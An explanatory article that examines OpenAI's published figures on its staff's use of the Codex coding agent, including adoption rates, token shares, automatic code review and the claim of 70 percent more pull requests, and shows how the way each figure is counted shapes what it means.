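# OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of Codex, and what they show about the pace of its research

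## What Codex is and what OpenAI has published about its own use of it

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI system that reads and changes the files of a software project and runs commands on a user's behalf. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells Codex to other firms and also uses it internally, and has published figures on that internal use since 2025. The two claims that drew attention to the subject appear in *Codex is now generally available* (2025), a product announcement from the company's developer conference of October 6, 2025. It reports that nearly all of OpenAI's engineers use Codex, and that those engineers merge about 70 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review.

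Businesses that are thinking of buying a coding agent have an interest in these figures. So do people who want to know how fast AI is advancing, because OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day. If the agents speed up that work, each generation of models could help to produce the next one sooner, a process that AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

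### The tool and its history

The name "Codex" covers a model, a harness and a set of "surfaces", according to Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, whose definition the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed in *How I think about Codex*. The model generates text, and the harness is the instructions and tools that let the model act on files and programs. Together they make up the agent. The surfaces are the places where a person can reach the agent, such as a terminal window or a chat program. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads the Codex product, described the agent in much the same way to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, and added that "there's very little that is specific to coding" in it.

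A chatbot asked about a bug explains how to fix it, while Codex can also make the fix itself. It can inspect a repository (the store that holds a project's code), edit the files, run commands and execute tests, according to freeCodeCamp's *The Codex Handbook*. The ways people use Codex and ChatGPT still overlap. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared how often the two products used external tools in the week before June 11, 2026. They counted turns, each consisting of one user request and all the work the agent does in response. Codex used at least one tool in 60.3 percent of turns, and ChatGPT did so in 21.9 percent. They note that tool use is only a rough sign of agency, but some Codex use is plainly just conversation.

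OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool with a limited scope, which users ran by typing requests into a text terminal. In May it opened a research preview of a cloud version, which works on a task in the background while the user does something else. By October users could also use Codex from their code editors and from Slack, the workplace chat program, where they tag Codex in a conversation and get back a link to the completed task. OpenAI released a desktop app in February 2026.

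The models in Codex also changed. During the preview, OpenAI advised users to hand over tasks that would take a person about an hour, or a few hundred lines of code. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) described a model that had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. When that model nears the limit of its context window, it prunes its history, keeps the most important parts and continues. Figures from the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026 therefore cover two rather different tools. A rise in use can mean that habits changed or that the tool became good enough to be worth using, and probably means both.

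Codex also spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in early June. About a fifth of them were "knowledge workers", who mainly used it to produce documents such as reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. At OpenAI, ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for work for the first few months after Codex's public release. By June 2026 every department, including Legal and Recruiting, used Codex as its main AI tool, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). A 2026 figure for "OpenAI workers" therefore includes lawyers and recruiters, while the two claims of October 2025 were about engineers.

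### How a request becomes a merged pull request

In OpenAI's guide to its own use of Codex, an engineer on the ChatGPT API describes noticing small fixes while busy with other work, sending them to Codex as tasks, and looking at the results later. For example, the problem might be a settings page that crashes when a customer leaves one field empty. The repair may be only three lines long, but starting on it by hand would mean putting the current work aside.

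So the engineer types a sentence or two describing the crash. Codex searches the repository for the code behind the settings page, works out what goes wrong, edits a separate copy of the files, perhaps adds a test for the empty field, and runs the tests. All the while the model is generating text: notes to itself, commands, code. Computer scientists measure this text in tokens, the small units in which most AI models read and write, and "output tokens" are the ones that the model generates. Everything from the engineer's request to the agent's final reply makes up one turn. If the engineer then asks for a different error message, a second turn begins. (OpenAI's staff do not always use the word this way. In a talk in December 2025 an engineer described a seven-hour run with more than 200 "turns" of work on tests, which sounds like a count of the agent's own steps.)

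Codex now opens a pull request, which is a request to add its change to the code that everyone shares. The pull request's page shows which lines the change would add and remove, usually with a short explanation. Automatic tests run again. Reviewers comment on the change, and the author, human or agent, revises it. Some pull requests end here because a reviewer rejects them or nobody needs them any more.

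*How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) summarizes a talk in which Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, said that Codex reviews every internal pull request. In November 2025, OpenAI advised customers to treat Codex as an additional reviewer, not as a replacement for human ones. Practice inside the company varies. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product team where people may review a pull request but do not have to, and agents often merge their own work.

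Merging adds the change to the shared code, and the three-line repair then counts as one merged pull request, whether Codex or the engineer wrote it. A much larger change also counts as one if it arrives as a single pull request. The seven-hour run in the December talk ended in a change of roughly 500 lines. A product engineer in the guide recalled merging four pull requests on a day full of meetings, while Codex worked in the background. A merge doesn't mean customers have the repair yet, since the company still has to release the new version.

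### What OpenAI has published

The main disclosures, in order of date:

- 2025, undated, from the research preview: OpenAI's guide *How OpenAI uses Codex*, with interviews and advice from its engineers.
- October 6, 2025: OpenAI's announcement at its developer conference that Codex was generally available.
- November 19, 2025: OpenAI's announcement of the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- December 4, 2025: Nicholson's summary of a talk by two staff members on the company's online forum.
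- February 11, 2026: Lopopolo's post on a team that had Codex write all of its code.
- June 2026: the usage paper by Johnston and colleagues, with a company post about it on June 25.
- September 6, 2026: OpenAI's first report on its research organization.
- November 18, 2026: OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", the second such report.

These documents differ widely in how much they explain about their methods. The two product announcements of 2025 each give the internal figures a sentence or two, among the features and customer stories, and explain nothing about method. The June paper, a work of economics, defines its populations, dates its measurement windows and describes how its classifiers work. The September report falls between these. In its methods appendix, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of its research organization, including people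 who build infrastructure or manage projects, and warns that its usage data cover most coding-agent use but not all of it.

All eight come from OpenAI. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that every statistic in the June paper came from a company with a direct financial incentive to promote the product. The paper's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors with university posts. OpenAI chose what to count and when to publish, and outsiders can seldom repeat the count. None of this is a reason to think the numbers are false, and hardly anyone else could have collected them.

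### Use, activity, output and progress

The repaired settings page leaves several traces in OpenAI's records, and they answer different questions.

The engineer sent Codex a request this week, so they count as a user. A measure of *use* shows how many people in a group used Codex at least once in a given period. It gives the same weight to someone who sent one request as to someone who kept ten agents running day and night. The October and November 2025 announcements and the December talk each include such a figure, and the June paper covers use in far more detail. The guide covers it only loosely, by naming teams that use Codex every day.

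The request also produced one turn, some minutes of running time and some output tokens. These measure *activity*, the amount of work that agents do. The June paper is mostly about activity, including how many agents people run at the same time, and both research reports contain such measures too. Unlike a headcount, activity separates occasional users from heavy ones. But an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach generates tokens for the whole hour, so a failure can add as much to the total as a success.

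*Finished output* means completed work, such as merged pull requests, lines of changed code, experiments that researchers have run and tasks that agents have completed successfully. The claim of 70 percent more pull requests is about output, as are the main figures in Lopopolo's post and several in the two research reports. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a press account of the November report, took its headline from the success rate on one kind of task. When Johnston and colleagues write that "output has grown rapidly", however, their evidence is a count of output tokens, which measures activity. They acknowledge this gap, citing work by the economist Mert Demirer and co-authors, who found that large gains on single tasks may carry over only imperfectly to final output because later human steps remain bottlenecks.

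*Research progress* here means OpenAI arriving at better or safer models sooner than it otherwise would have. The settings page and most of the disclosures have no bearing on it. The guide lists Security, Product Engineering, Frontend, API, Infrastructure and Performance Engineering among the teams that use Codex, but no research team, and the 2025 announcements refer to engineers in general. Only the two research reports address progress directly, and most of their measures belong to the other three kinds. In the November report, OpenAI sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and "OpenAI ECI", presumably the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Of these three, only a capability score describes the models that the research produces, and it can rise for reasons other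 than coding agents, such as more computing power.

In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because research has many possible bottlenecks. It added that the amount of code its teams write is easy to measure but hard to interpret. It also called the findings consistent with many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That assessment rests partly on the judgment of people who work there, which counts of users, tokens or pull requests cannot replace.

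## How many staff use Codex, and how that is counted

Since October 2025 OpenAI has given several figures for the share of its staff who use Codex. The group of staff counted and the period covered both vary across these figures, so their rise from 92 to 95 to about 98 percent may not reflect a steady increase in use.

VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025* (2025) and a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who had watched the videos, reported some of the numbers given on stage at the October 2025 conference. For the December talk, OpenAI's transcript, *Event Replay*, gives Romain Huet's own words. Drew Johnston and OpenAI's chief economist Ronnie Chatterji, who co-wrote the June 2026 paper, restated its result in a talk that July (OpenAI's *Event Replay*, 2026).

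| Rate | Group | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "just over half" | engineers | July 2025, window not given | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| "nearly all" | engineers | October 2025, window not given | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| 92 percent | technical staff | "daily" | VentureBeat and Tunguz, October 2025 |
| 95 percent | engineers | weekly | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| over 92 percent | technical staff | not given | OpenAI, December 2025 |
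| about 98 percent | staff active on ChatGPT or Codex | 28 days | Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 |
| more than 95 percent | "people at the company" | past month | OpenAI, July 2026 |

Engineers presumably use a coding tool more than other staff do. "Technical staff" is probably a wider group, since Johnston is an economist and his title is "Member of Technical Staff". Leaving out people like him, or moving to a weekly window, could therefore explain the whole rise from 92 to 95 percent. The June figure includes lawyers and recruiters, which should lower the rate, but it also uses a longer window of four weeks, which raises it.

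Two comparisons use the same group at both dates. In October 2025, OpenAI compared engineers' use of Codex that month with their use in July. The second comparison uses the June paper's data, from which The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026) put the share of staff using Codex at roughly 40 percent in August 2025 and nearly 98 percent in June 2026. Both show a large rise, and most of the rise among engineers had happened by the autumn of 2025.

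### Whether "daily" is right

VentureBeat reported that 92 percent of technical staff use Codex daily, and Tunguz also wrote "daily", but OpenAI's published wording doesn't support that. Huet told his audience in December that the figure was "over 92 percent, if I recall correctly" and might be higher by then, but he didn't say how often people used the tool. Nicholson, summarizing the talk, wrote "above 92%", also without a frequency. The October announcement contains neither a percentage nor a frequency. A speaker at the conference may well have said "daily", since two listeners wrote it down, but the only frequency OpenAI put in writing that autumn was weekly.

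The difference between a weekly and a daily rate is large. Someone who asks Codex one question every Tuesday is counted in the weekly rate every week, but in the daily rate only on Tuesdays.

OpenAI's September report makes the daily version hard to accept, at least for researchers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, and that daily use by the median researcher developed in the months up to mid-August. Modest use can still be daily, but if 92 percent of technical staff had used Codex every day in October 2025, OpenAI would hardly have presented daily use as new ten months later.

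It is also unclear what counts as use. According to a rough transcript in Learning Library's *Codeex*, Thibault Sottiaux said in a late 2025 interview that staff have no choice about Codex reviewing their code. An engineer who never prompts Codex still gets its comments on every pull request. OpenAI has not said whether these automatic reviews count toward the 92 or the 95 percent. If they do, the rate partly measures how many people submitted code that week.

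### How the June 2026 paper counts

Johnston and colleagues define their measure much more exactly. It is the share of people active on ChatGPT or Codex during the preceding 28 days who had been active on Codex at least once. The calculation excludes staff who used neither product.

An invented company of 100 people, 40 of them engineers, shows how much such choices matter. Over four weeks, 90 people use Codex at least once, 4 use only ChatGPT, and 6 use neither because they are on leave or not interested. In the last week 75 people use Codex, 38 of them engineers. On the last day 50 people use it. All of these rates are then correct:

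- 50 percent of staff, by the day
- 75 percent of staff, by the week
- 95 percent of engineers, by the week
- 90 percent of staff, over four weeks
- 96 percent of staff active on either product, over four weeks (90 of 94)

If the company published the engineers' 95 percent one autumn and a 96 percent of the last kind the following summer, Codex use would seem to have risen slightly, even if nobody had changed their habits. The last rate can also fall when nobody has given up Codex. If the six absentees came back and each asked ChatGPT a single question, the denominator would grow to 100 and the rate would drop to 90 percent.

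Leaving out staff who used neither product in a month probably makes little difference at OpenAI, because few employees of an AI company are likely to go that long without using one. Even if 5 percent of staff did, 98 percent of active staff would still be about 93 percent of all staff.

The long window matters more, because a four-week count includes anyone who opened Codex once out of curiosity. In August 2025, when roughly 40 percent of active staff were using Codex, the average worker used less than 10 percent of their tokens on it, according to OpenAI's post about the paper. If the other 60 percent used none on it, Codex users averaged less than a quarter of their tokens on it. Many of them were presumably trying it out.

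### The order in which departments switched

Johnston and colleagues mostly track the share of each person's Codex and ChatGPT output tokens that comes from Codex because, they say, counts of users miss much of the shift from chatbots to agents. OpenAI says Codex became a department's "primary AI tool" when this share, averaged over the people in the department, passed one half.

Engineers were the first group to pass 50 percent Codex usage, by December 2025, about two months after OpenAI announced that nearly all of them used the tool. By March 2026 Codex accounted for more than 90 percent of the average engineer's usage. In legal and recruiting, the share was still close to zero in January, but it rose to about 20 percent by early April and to roughly 75 percent within another month. Finance passed 50 percent at around the same time. By June the average engineer generated 99 percent of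 their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85 percent.

In the July talk, OpenAI's economists said that whole departments had switched in two or three weeks. They argued that Codex had long been capable of much of this work, and that a team then needed a champion and a willingness to rethink its routines.

A share of tokens can exaggerate such a switch, because an agent generates far more text per request than a chatbot does. Suppose that a typical ChatGPT answer runs to 500 tokens and a typical Codex task to 20,000 (both figures are made up). A lawyer who sends seven requests to ChatGPT and one to Codex would then generate 85 percent of their tokens on Codex. To reach the engineers' 99 percent, a person would have to send Codex about seven requests in every ten. So lawyers and engineers may differ much more in how often they use Codex than the 85 and 99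 percent suggest, and some lawyers for whom Codex is the "primary" tool may still send most of their questions to ChatGPT.

OpenAI also reported that the number of non-developers using Codex inside the company rose 12-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. Outside the company, the number rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organizational users. OpenAI attributed the difference to its own staff having started from a higher base. People are grouped by what they use Codex for, not by their job. An automated classifier labels each request, and a person's most frequent label over 30 days determines their group. Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against job titles for a small sample of employees, and more than 90 percent of the engineers were classified as developers. But the non-developer count would still include an engineer who mostly has Codex write memos, and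 omit a recruiter who mostly uses it to build scripts.

### The comparison with users outside OpenAI

The paper applies the same 28-day rule to everyone else. As of June 2026, 17.3 percent of active organizational users (those on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans) had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 percent of individual users (those on free or paid personal plans).

The individual figure is weak evidence about the tool because its denominator includes everyone who opened ChatGPT in the past month, and most of those people have no use for a coding agent.

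The 17.3 percent is a fairer comparison, but it understates how far agents have spread in other companies because it covers only OpenAI's products. If a firm's programmers work all day in Claude Code, a competing agent from Anthropic, and use ChatGPT only for emails, the paper counts them as not having adopted Codex, even though they use an agent. OpenAI's own staff have less reason to use a competitor's product. Access to agents also differs. The interviewer in the Learning Library transcript had seen organizations whose IT policy allowed only engineers to use such tools.

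However, the 28-day rule inflates outside companies' usage figures more than OpenAI's. It leaves out of the denominator any office worker who never opens the ChatGPT account their employer pays for, and outside companies probably have many more such workers.

Johnston and colleagues argue from the gap that a capable model isn't enough, because if it were, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They also found that use at OpenAI in the second half of 2025 was much like use at its business customers in June 2026, with engineers ahead of other departments. That is consistent with OpenAI being early, but it doesn't show that the others will follow. In the July talk, the economists raised the possibility that the company is just unusual.

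### Altman's remark about new code

A live news item from the October 2025 conference, *Sam Altman* (2025), quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users." The statement is about code written by people who use Codex, and doesn't give the share that Codex itself wrote.

Altman was describing code written by people who use Codex, and he did not say how much of it they write themselves. Suppose 100 engineers each add 1,000 lines a week, and 95 of them have Codex write 100 of their 1,000 lines. Codex users then account for 95,000 of the 100,000 new lines, which is "almost all", while Codex itself has written 9,500. Altman's statement would be equally true whether Codex had written one line or 900 for each of those users.

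So the remark adds almost no information beyond the adoption rate. When nearly all engineers use a tool, nearly all code comes from people who use it, unless the few who don't are extraordinarily productive.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He added that it was hard to know what percentage was not written by AI. His figure is about authorship, unlike Altman's "almost all", so the difference between the two does not show a decline.

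### Self-reporting and encouragement

In its article on the June paper, The Next Web objected that near-universal use inside a company that sells the product "is not the same as organic demand", and that no independent party had verified any of the figures. It added that OpenAI might be heading for a stock-market listing and had investors to impress.

Both objections are fair. Employees may use their employer's product for reasons besides its usefulness: it is free for them, their managers like them to use it, they are testing it for customers, or a colleague built it.

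But The Next Web also faulted the paper for not saying whether OpenAI gives staff incentives or encouragement to use Codex, though the paper does describe encouragement. Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI "an unusually favorable environment" for such tools, citing low cost of use, strong organizational support, common training and informal sharing of know-how. A footnote adds that staff face no limits on how much AI they use. The paper also says that Codex's spread from engineering to the other departments coincided with "a broader internal effort to adopt Codex across workflows", with training sessions and regular feedback. It states that OpenAI is not representative of the typical organization. In July, after the article appeared, OpenAI's economists went further and said leaders encouraged staff to use the tools as widely as possible.

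The criticism is right about incentives in the narrower sense, because the paper does not discuss targets, bonuses or performance reviews. These can strongly affect how much staff use a tool. Meta, for example, introduced a leaderboard in April 2026 that tracks token consumption by team, according to The Next Web. Under such a scheme, staff will use some tokens just to raise their team's ranking.

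Loyalty to their employer can't fully explain why staff use Codex, however, because ChatGPT is also an OpenAI product and was just as available to them. Staff mostly stayed with ChatGPT for months after Codex came out. They may have switched later because Codex improved, because management pushed it harder, or both.

For engineers, the better tool seems the more likely cause. Huet dated the turning point to the summer of 2025, when in his view the models became good enough to do a meaningful amount of work, and the engineers' use of Codex rose over the following months. The lawyers and recruiters switched in April 2026, after months of product improvements and during the company's training effort, so nobody can use these data to separate the two causes in their case.

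## What staff use Codex for

OpenAI's 2025 guide to its own use of Codex collects examples from its engineers. The June 2026 paper by Johnston and colleagues sorts staff requests into categories and measures how common each is. Automatic code review, which needs no request, appears only in other sources.

### The seven uses in OpenAI's guide

OpenAI compiled the guide from interviews with its engineers and from "internal usage data" that it does not describe. The guide sorts the results into seven uses, each with quotes from staff and sample requests for customers to try.

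*Code understanding* means asking Codex how existing software works. For example, an engineer on call for emergencies pastes in a stack trace (a record of what a program was doing when it failed) and asks which files handle logins. The answer shortens the search for the fault but produces no pull request. In the December 2025 talk that OpenAI transcribed, the engineer Aaron Friel said that he teaches less technical colleagues to use Slack to ask Codex about the code. He admitted that it often answers their questions better than he does.

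*Refactoring and migrations* are changes to how code is built that leave its behavior much the same. One engineer had Codex replace every call to an outdated function and open the pull request, which took minutes instead of the hours it would have taken by hand. In a December demonstration, Friel asked Codex to rewrite an entire tool in another programming language and test the new version against the old one. The run took about 12 hours, and he thought an engineer might need weeks. He was using his own modified version of Codex, though, and had run the experiment several times to compare the results.

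For *test coverage*, an engineer points Codex at poorly tested parts of the software in the evening and by morning has pull requests with new tests. For *performance*, another says five minutes spent on a prompt saves 30 minutes of work. This estimate is the closest thing in the guide to a measured benefit, and it is unclear whether it includes the time needed to check the result.

The other three uses are *development velocity*, *staying in flow* and *exploration*. Under velocity, an engineer credits Codex with three or four low-priority fixes that would otherwise have sat in the backlog. Those fixes are extra work, so they raise the number of pull requests even if the engineer finishes nothing else sooner. Under exploration, an engineer who has just fixed a bug asks where similar bugs might be and then starts follow-up tasks.

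These seven uses overlap, so nobody could count how often staff use Codex for each one. "Velocity" and "flow" are benefits more than kinds of work, and a small repair made between meetings could fit under either.

All 15 staff quotes in the guide are favorable, and OpenAI gives no frequencies or failure rates. But its advice to customers shows that failures were common enough to plan for. OpenAI recommends a better setup to reduce Codex's "error rate" and suggests having Codex attempt a task several times so the user can pick the best result. Most of the engineers quoted seem to do much of the work themselves, unlike the team Lopopolo described, which wrote no code by hand.

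### Automatic code review

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained Codex to review every internal pull request, whether or not the author asks. Many engineers also request a review before they submit their code. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said in Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI’s Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten* that many teams don't let their members switch the reviewer off, which suggests that other teams do.

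Earlier AI reviewers were usually given only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. They were fast, but they often missed how a change would affect the rest of the software. Codex can search the whole repository and run code before it comments.

It doesn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to be worth the attention it costs, and they express that worth as

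P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Here P is a probability and C is a cost. A comment with an even chance of preventing a ten-hour outage is easily worth 15 minutes of checking, but a correct comment about a typo in a researcher's private notebook may not be worth making. The team therefore favored precision (the share of comments that are right) over recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds). It accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because engineers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

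OpenAI's staff say the reviewer catches serious problems. Trębacz and colleagues credit it with preventing launch-blocking issues and "multiple critical failures", and with helping to validate important experiments. In December, Huet spoke of complex bugs that could have reached customers. Sottiaux says Codex finds critical issues in the days before every launch. None of these accounts describes a particular bug.

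OpenAI's best figure is that engineers respond to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments by changing the code, so they don't simply ignore it. But an engineer may make a harmless change just to settle a comment, especially when Codex can do the editing, and may also put off fixing a real bug. More than 80 percent of reactions to comments are positive, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't react.

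Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. That would be better evidence, since it concerns the software itself, but they give no number. The models that write code were improving at the same time, so the reviewer may not be the only cause of the decline.

One worry about Codex's code reviews is that the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, and 46 percent of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both, but they don't say how often it comments on human-written pull requests, which a full comparison would require. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the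 bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. That test could not reveal bugs that earlier reviews had missed.

In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz explained why better evidence is hard to get. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but they struggled to tell whether comments on other people's code were right. Even with her own code, she more than once thought a comment was wrong and found only after an hour of digging that Codex was right. She also said that some colleagues had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, though problems that slipped past it were not yet prominent.

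### How the June 2026 paper sorts requests

Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier, an AI model that reads each request and assigns it to one main category. The choice depends on the result the user wants, not on the tools Codex happens to use along the way. If an engineer asks Codex to repair a crash, the request counts as code implementation even if Codex spends most of its time running tests. There are ten main categories, divided into some 40 narrower ones:

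| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Code implementation | new features, bug fixes, refactoring |
| Code understanding | questions about existing code, plans for changes |
| Code validation | testing, security audits |
| Engineering operations | managing pull requests, releasing software, running jobs, investigating outages |
| Application management | configuring Codex, entering data, operating websites |
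| Data analysis | retrieving, cleaning and interpreting data |
| Research | searching internal documents, the web and market information |
| Knowledge artifacts | documents, slides, spreadsheets, images |
| Collaboration | messages, meetings, schedules, task lists |
| Business function workflows | finance, sales, recruiting, legal and similar processes |

The economists compared OpenAI with other users by calculating the share of each person's requests that fell into each category over 28 days, then averaging those shares across people. Everyone counts equally, however much they use Codex. If an engineer makes 99 requests about code and a recruiter makes one request for help with an email, the average share for code is 50 percent, although 99 percent of all requests are about code.

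Software work was the most common use of Codex both at OpenAI and among outside users. Research, business function workflows and engineering operations made up a larger share of requests from OpenAI's staff, while users at other organizations concentrated on writing and understanding code. Johnston and colleagues suggest that work at OpenAI may be more experimental or closer to infrastructure.

Part of the difference probably comes from who uses Codex. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff do, so its average includes recruiters and accountants. Elsewhere, Codex was less common and engineers were ahead of other departments in adopting it. Even if engineers everywhere used Codex in the same way, OpenAI's average would contain more business work. But the mix of users can't explain OpenAI's higher share of engineering operations, since recruiters and accountants presumably pull that share down.

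The "research" category covers looking things up, and AI research would mostly fall under other categories. A scientist who has Codex launch a batch of training runs is probably making an engineering operations request, and asking what the results mean counts as data analysis. A larger research share at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about how much AI research its staff do with Codex. The company's September report sorts research work by a different scheme, from the research institute Epoch AI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

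### Managers and individual contributors

The paper also compares managers with individual contributors, who do not manage other people. At OpenAI, individual contributors devote relatively large shares of their Codex output to engineering operations, while managers and executives devote more of theirs to collaboration.

*How OpenAI's Codex Team Works and Leverages AI* (Ojstersek, 2026) gives an example of what "collaboration" can include. While the Codex team spent a one-hour session testing its app, the team's only product manager used Codex to sort more than 100 reported issues, rank them and assign them to colleagues. Sottiaux, who told Ojstersek the story, said the team fixed most of the issues within a day.

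At other organizations, engineering operations account for the largest share of Codex use at most levels of seniority. Early-career staff and contractors do a lot of code implementation, and managers and executives produce more documents and other knowledge artifacts. Johnston and colleagues warn against concluding that junior staff use Codex to write code and senior staff use it to manage.

These shares are based on output tokens, while the comparison between OpenAI and outside users is based on requests. One long coding task can produce more tokens than dozens of short messages, so code could be a manager's largest category even if most of their requests were about meetings.

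### How well the classifiers work

Johnston and colleagues used several classifiers and tested them to very different degrees:

- For the classifier that separates developers from other users, the comparison with job titles also covered sales staff. It labeled more than 90 percent of them as general knowledge workers, a result similar to that for engineers.
- For the classifier that sorts outside users' job titles, they list the most common real titles in each group and leave readers to judge. Most look right, but the "security" group mixes cybersecurity engineers with senior asset protection managers, who in many companies work to prevent theft.
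- For the classifier that estimates how long a task would take a person, they used 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). They applied it only to individual users outside OpenAI.

OpenAI published the definitions for the task classifier, which produces the categories in the table, but no test of its accuracy. The chart that compares OpenAI with outside users has error bars, but these reflect only the use of a 4 percent sample of outside users, not any errors the classifier might make by regularly confusing two categories.

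### Staff outside engineering

In its post about the paper, OpenAI reported that more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. This figure is also a share of output tokens, so engineering and coding may make up a smaller share of their requests.

In the July talk, which OpenAI (2026) transcribed, Johnston described how a colleague with no programming experience came to do such work. She is the chief of staff of OpenAI's economics team, which had about 500 applications to a program for outside researchers in one spreadsheet. She had Codex turn it into a website where reviewers could read and rate each application, with their ratings added to the spreadsheet. Johnston said this sped up the review "a ton". He also said that in most jobs people would have just used the spreadsheet, which would have been painful but fine.

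In the paper's scheme, building an internal tool counts as code implementation, even though she was trying to get applications reviewed. So some of the "more than a quarter" may be ordinary office work that business staff now do by having Codex write a small program, rather than work they have taken over from engineers.

Customers' staff show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* analyzed more than 10 million messages from business customers and classed nearly 75 percent of those sent to agents as coding or as "system and agent operations". Even in recruiting, such operations made up 32 percent. Some of these messages are probably about setting up the agents, judging by the category's name.

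Codex can also be useful to people whose work has little to do with code. One of OpenAI's (2026) "illustrative examples" is Chad Nelson, a creative specialist who had one day to develop advertising ideas for a new client. He would normally have pursued five directions, or perhaps ten with enough time. With Codex he produced 50 and kept the best ten. That is about as many as he might have developed without Codex, but he chose them from 50, so they may well have been better. OpenAI doesn't report whether the client used any of them.

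### Where the guide and the measured mix agree

The guide and the paper, published about a year apart, both describe engineers using Codex for much more than writing new code. In the guide, engineers ask it to explain systems and write tests. In the paper, code understanding, code validation and engineering operations are all among the most common categories. The guide gives much less attention to engineering operations, either because staff began delegating them later or because OpenAI preferred to show other uses.

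Neither source shows how well the work turned out. OpenAI selected the guide's examples, which are all successes. The paper's classifier records what a user asked for, so failed requests count as much as completed ones, and each repeated attempt counts as another request. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) noted that the paper does not directly prove gains in productivity or software quality.

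The guide and the paper also don't show how much of the work people would have done without Codex. The backlog fixes and the chief of staff's website were extra work, but the paper's categories don't separate such work from tasks that Codex only sped up. OpenAI has published how often code authors act on Codex's review comments, but the paper has no category specifically for code review, so it doesn't show what share of Codex's work is review.

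## The claim of 70 percent more pull requests

Between October 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI and its staff said at least five times that engineers who use Codex produce about 70 percent more pull requests. They did not always describe the same comparison, and some comparisons could show a 70 percent gap even if Codex had no effect.

### The versions of the claim

Two of the versions appeared outside OpenAI's publications. Tunguz reported one in *Congratulations, Robot. You’ve been promoted*. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's API platform, gave the other in February 2026 in *Engineers are becoming sorcerers*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast.

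| Date | Source | Claim about Codex users | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, 2025 | OpenAI | they "merge 70% more pull requests each week" | not stated |
| October 2025 | Tunguz | they generate 72 percent more | staff "who don't use AI" |
| November 19, 2025 | OpenAI | they "ship roughly 70% more pull requests" | themselves before adopting Codex |
| December 2025 | Huet, in OpenAI's transcript | they produce "on average, 70% more PRs" | not stated, probably non-users |
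| February 2026 | Wu, on Lenny's Podcast | heavier users open 70 percent more | engineers who use Codex less |

The October announcement gives the 70 percent figure right after the growth in adoption since July, so a reader could take it as a rise over the same months. It would then also be close to a rise for the whole company, since nearly all engineers were using Codex by October.

These comparisons would normally give different results. Codex users can merge 70 percent more pull requests than non-users, and also 70 percent more than they used to, only if non-users now merge as many as the users did before Codex. That would be a coincidence, and it is more likely that OpenAI made one calculation and its staff described it from memory in different ways.

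OpenAI has not published that calculation. To interpret the result, readers would need to know:

- the dates of the two periods, if OpenAI compared two periods
- the baseline, meaning how many pull requests engineers merged per week without Codex
- how many engineers the figure covers, and whether they include managers, researchers and new hires
- how large the pull requests were
- how many of the merged changes engineers later reverted, or undid
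- which other differences OpenAI controlled for, such as seniority or type of work

Huet's "on average" could mean the average of each engineer's percentage increase or the percentage increase in the group's total, and the two can differ widely. Suppose one engineer goes from 1 pull request a week to 2, and another from 20 to 22. The average of their percentage increases is 55 percent, but their combined total rises from 21 to 24, or about 14 percent.

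### Later figures

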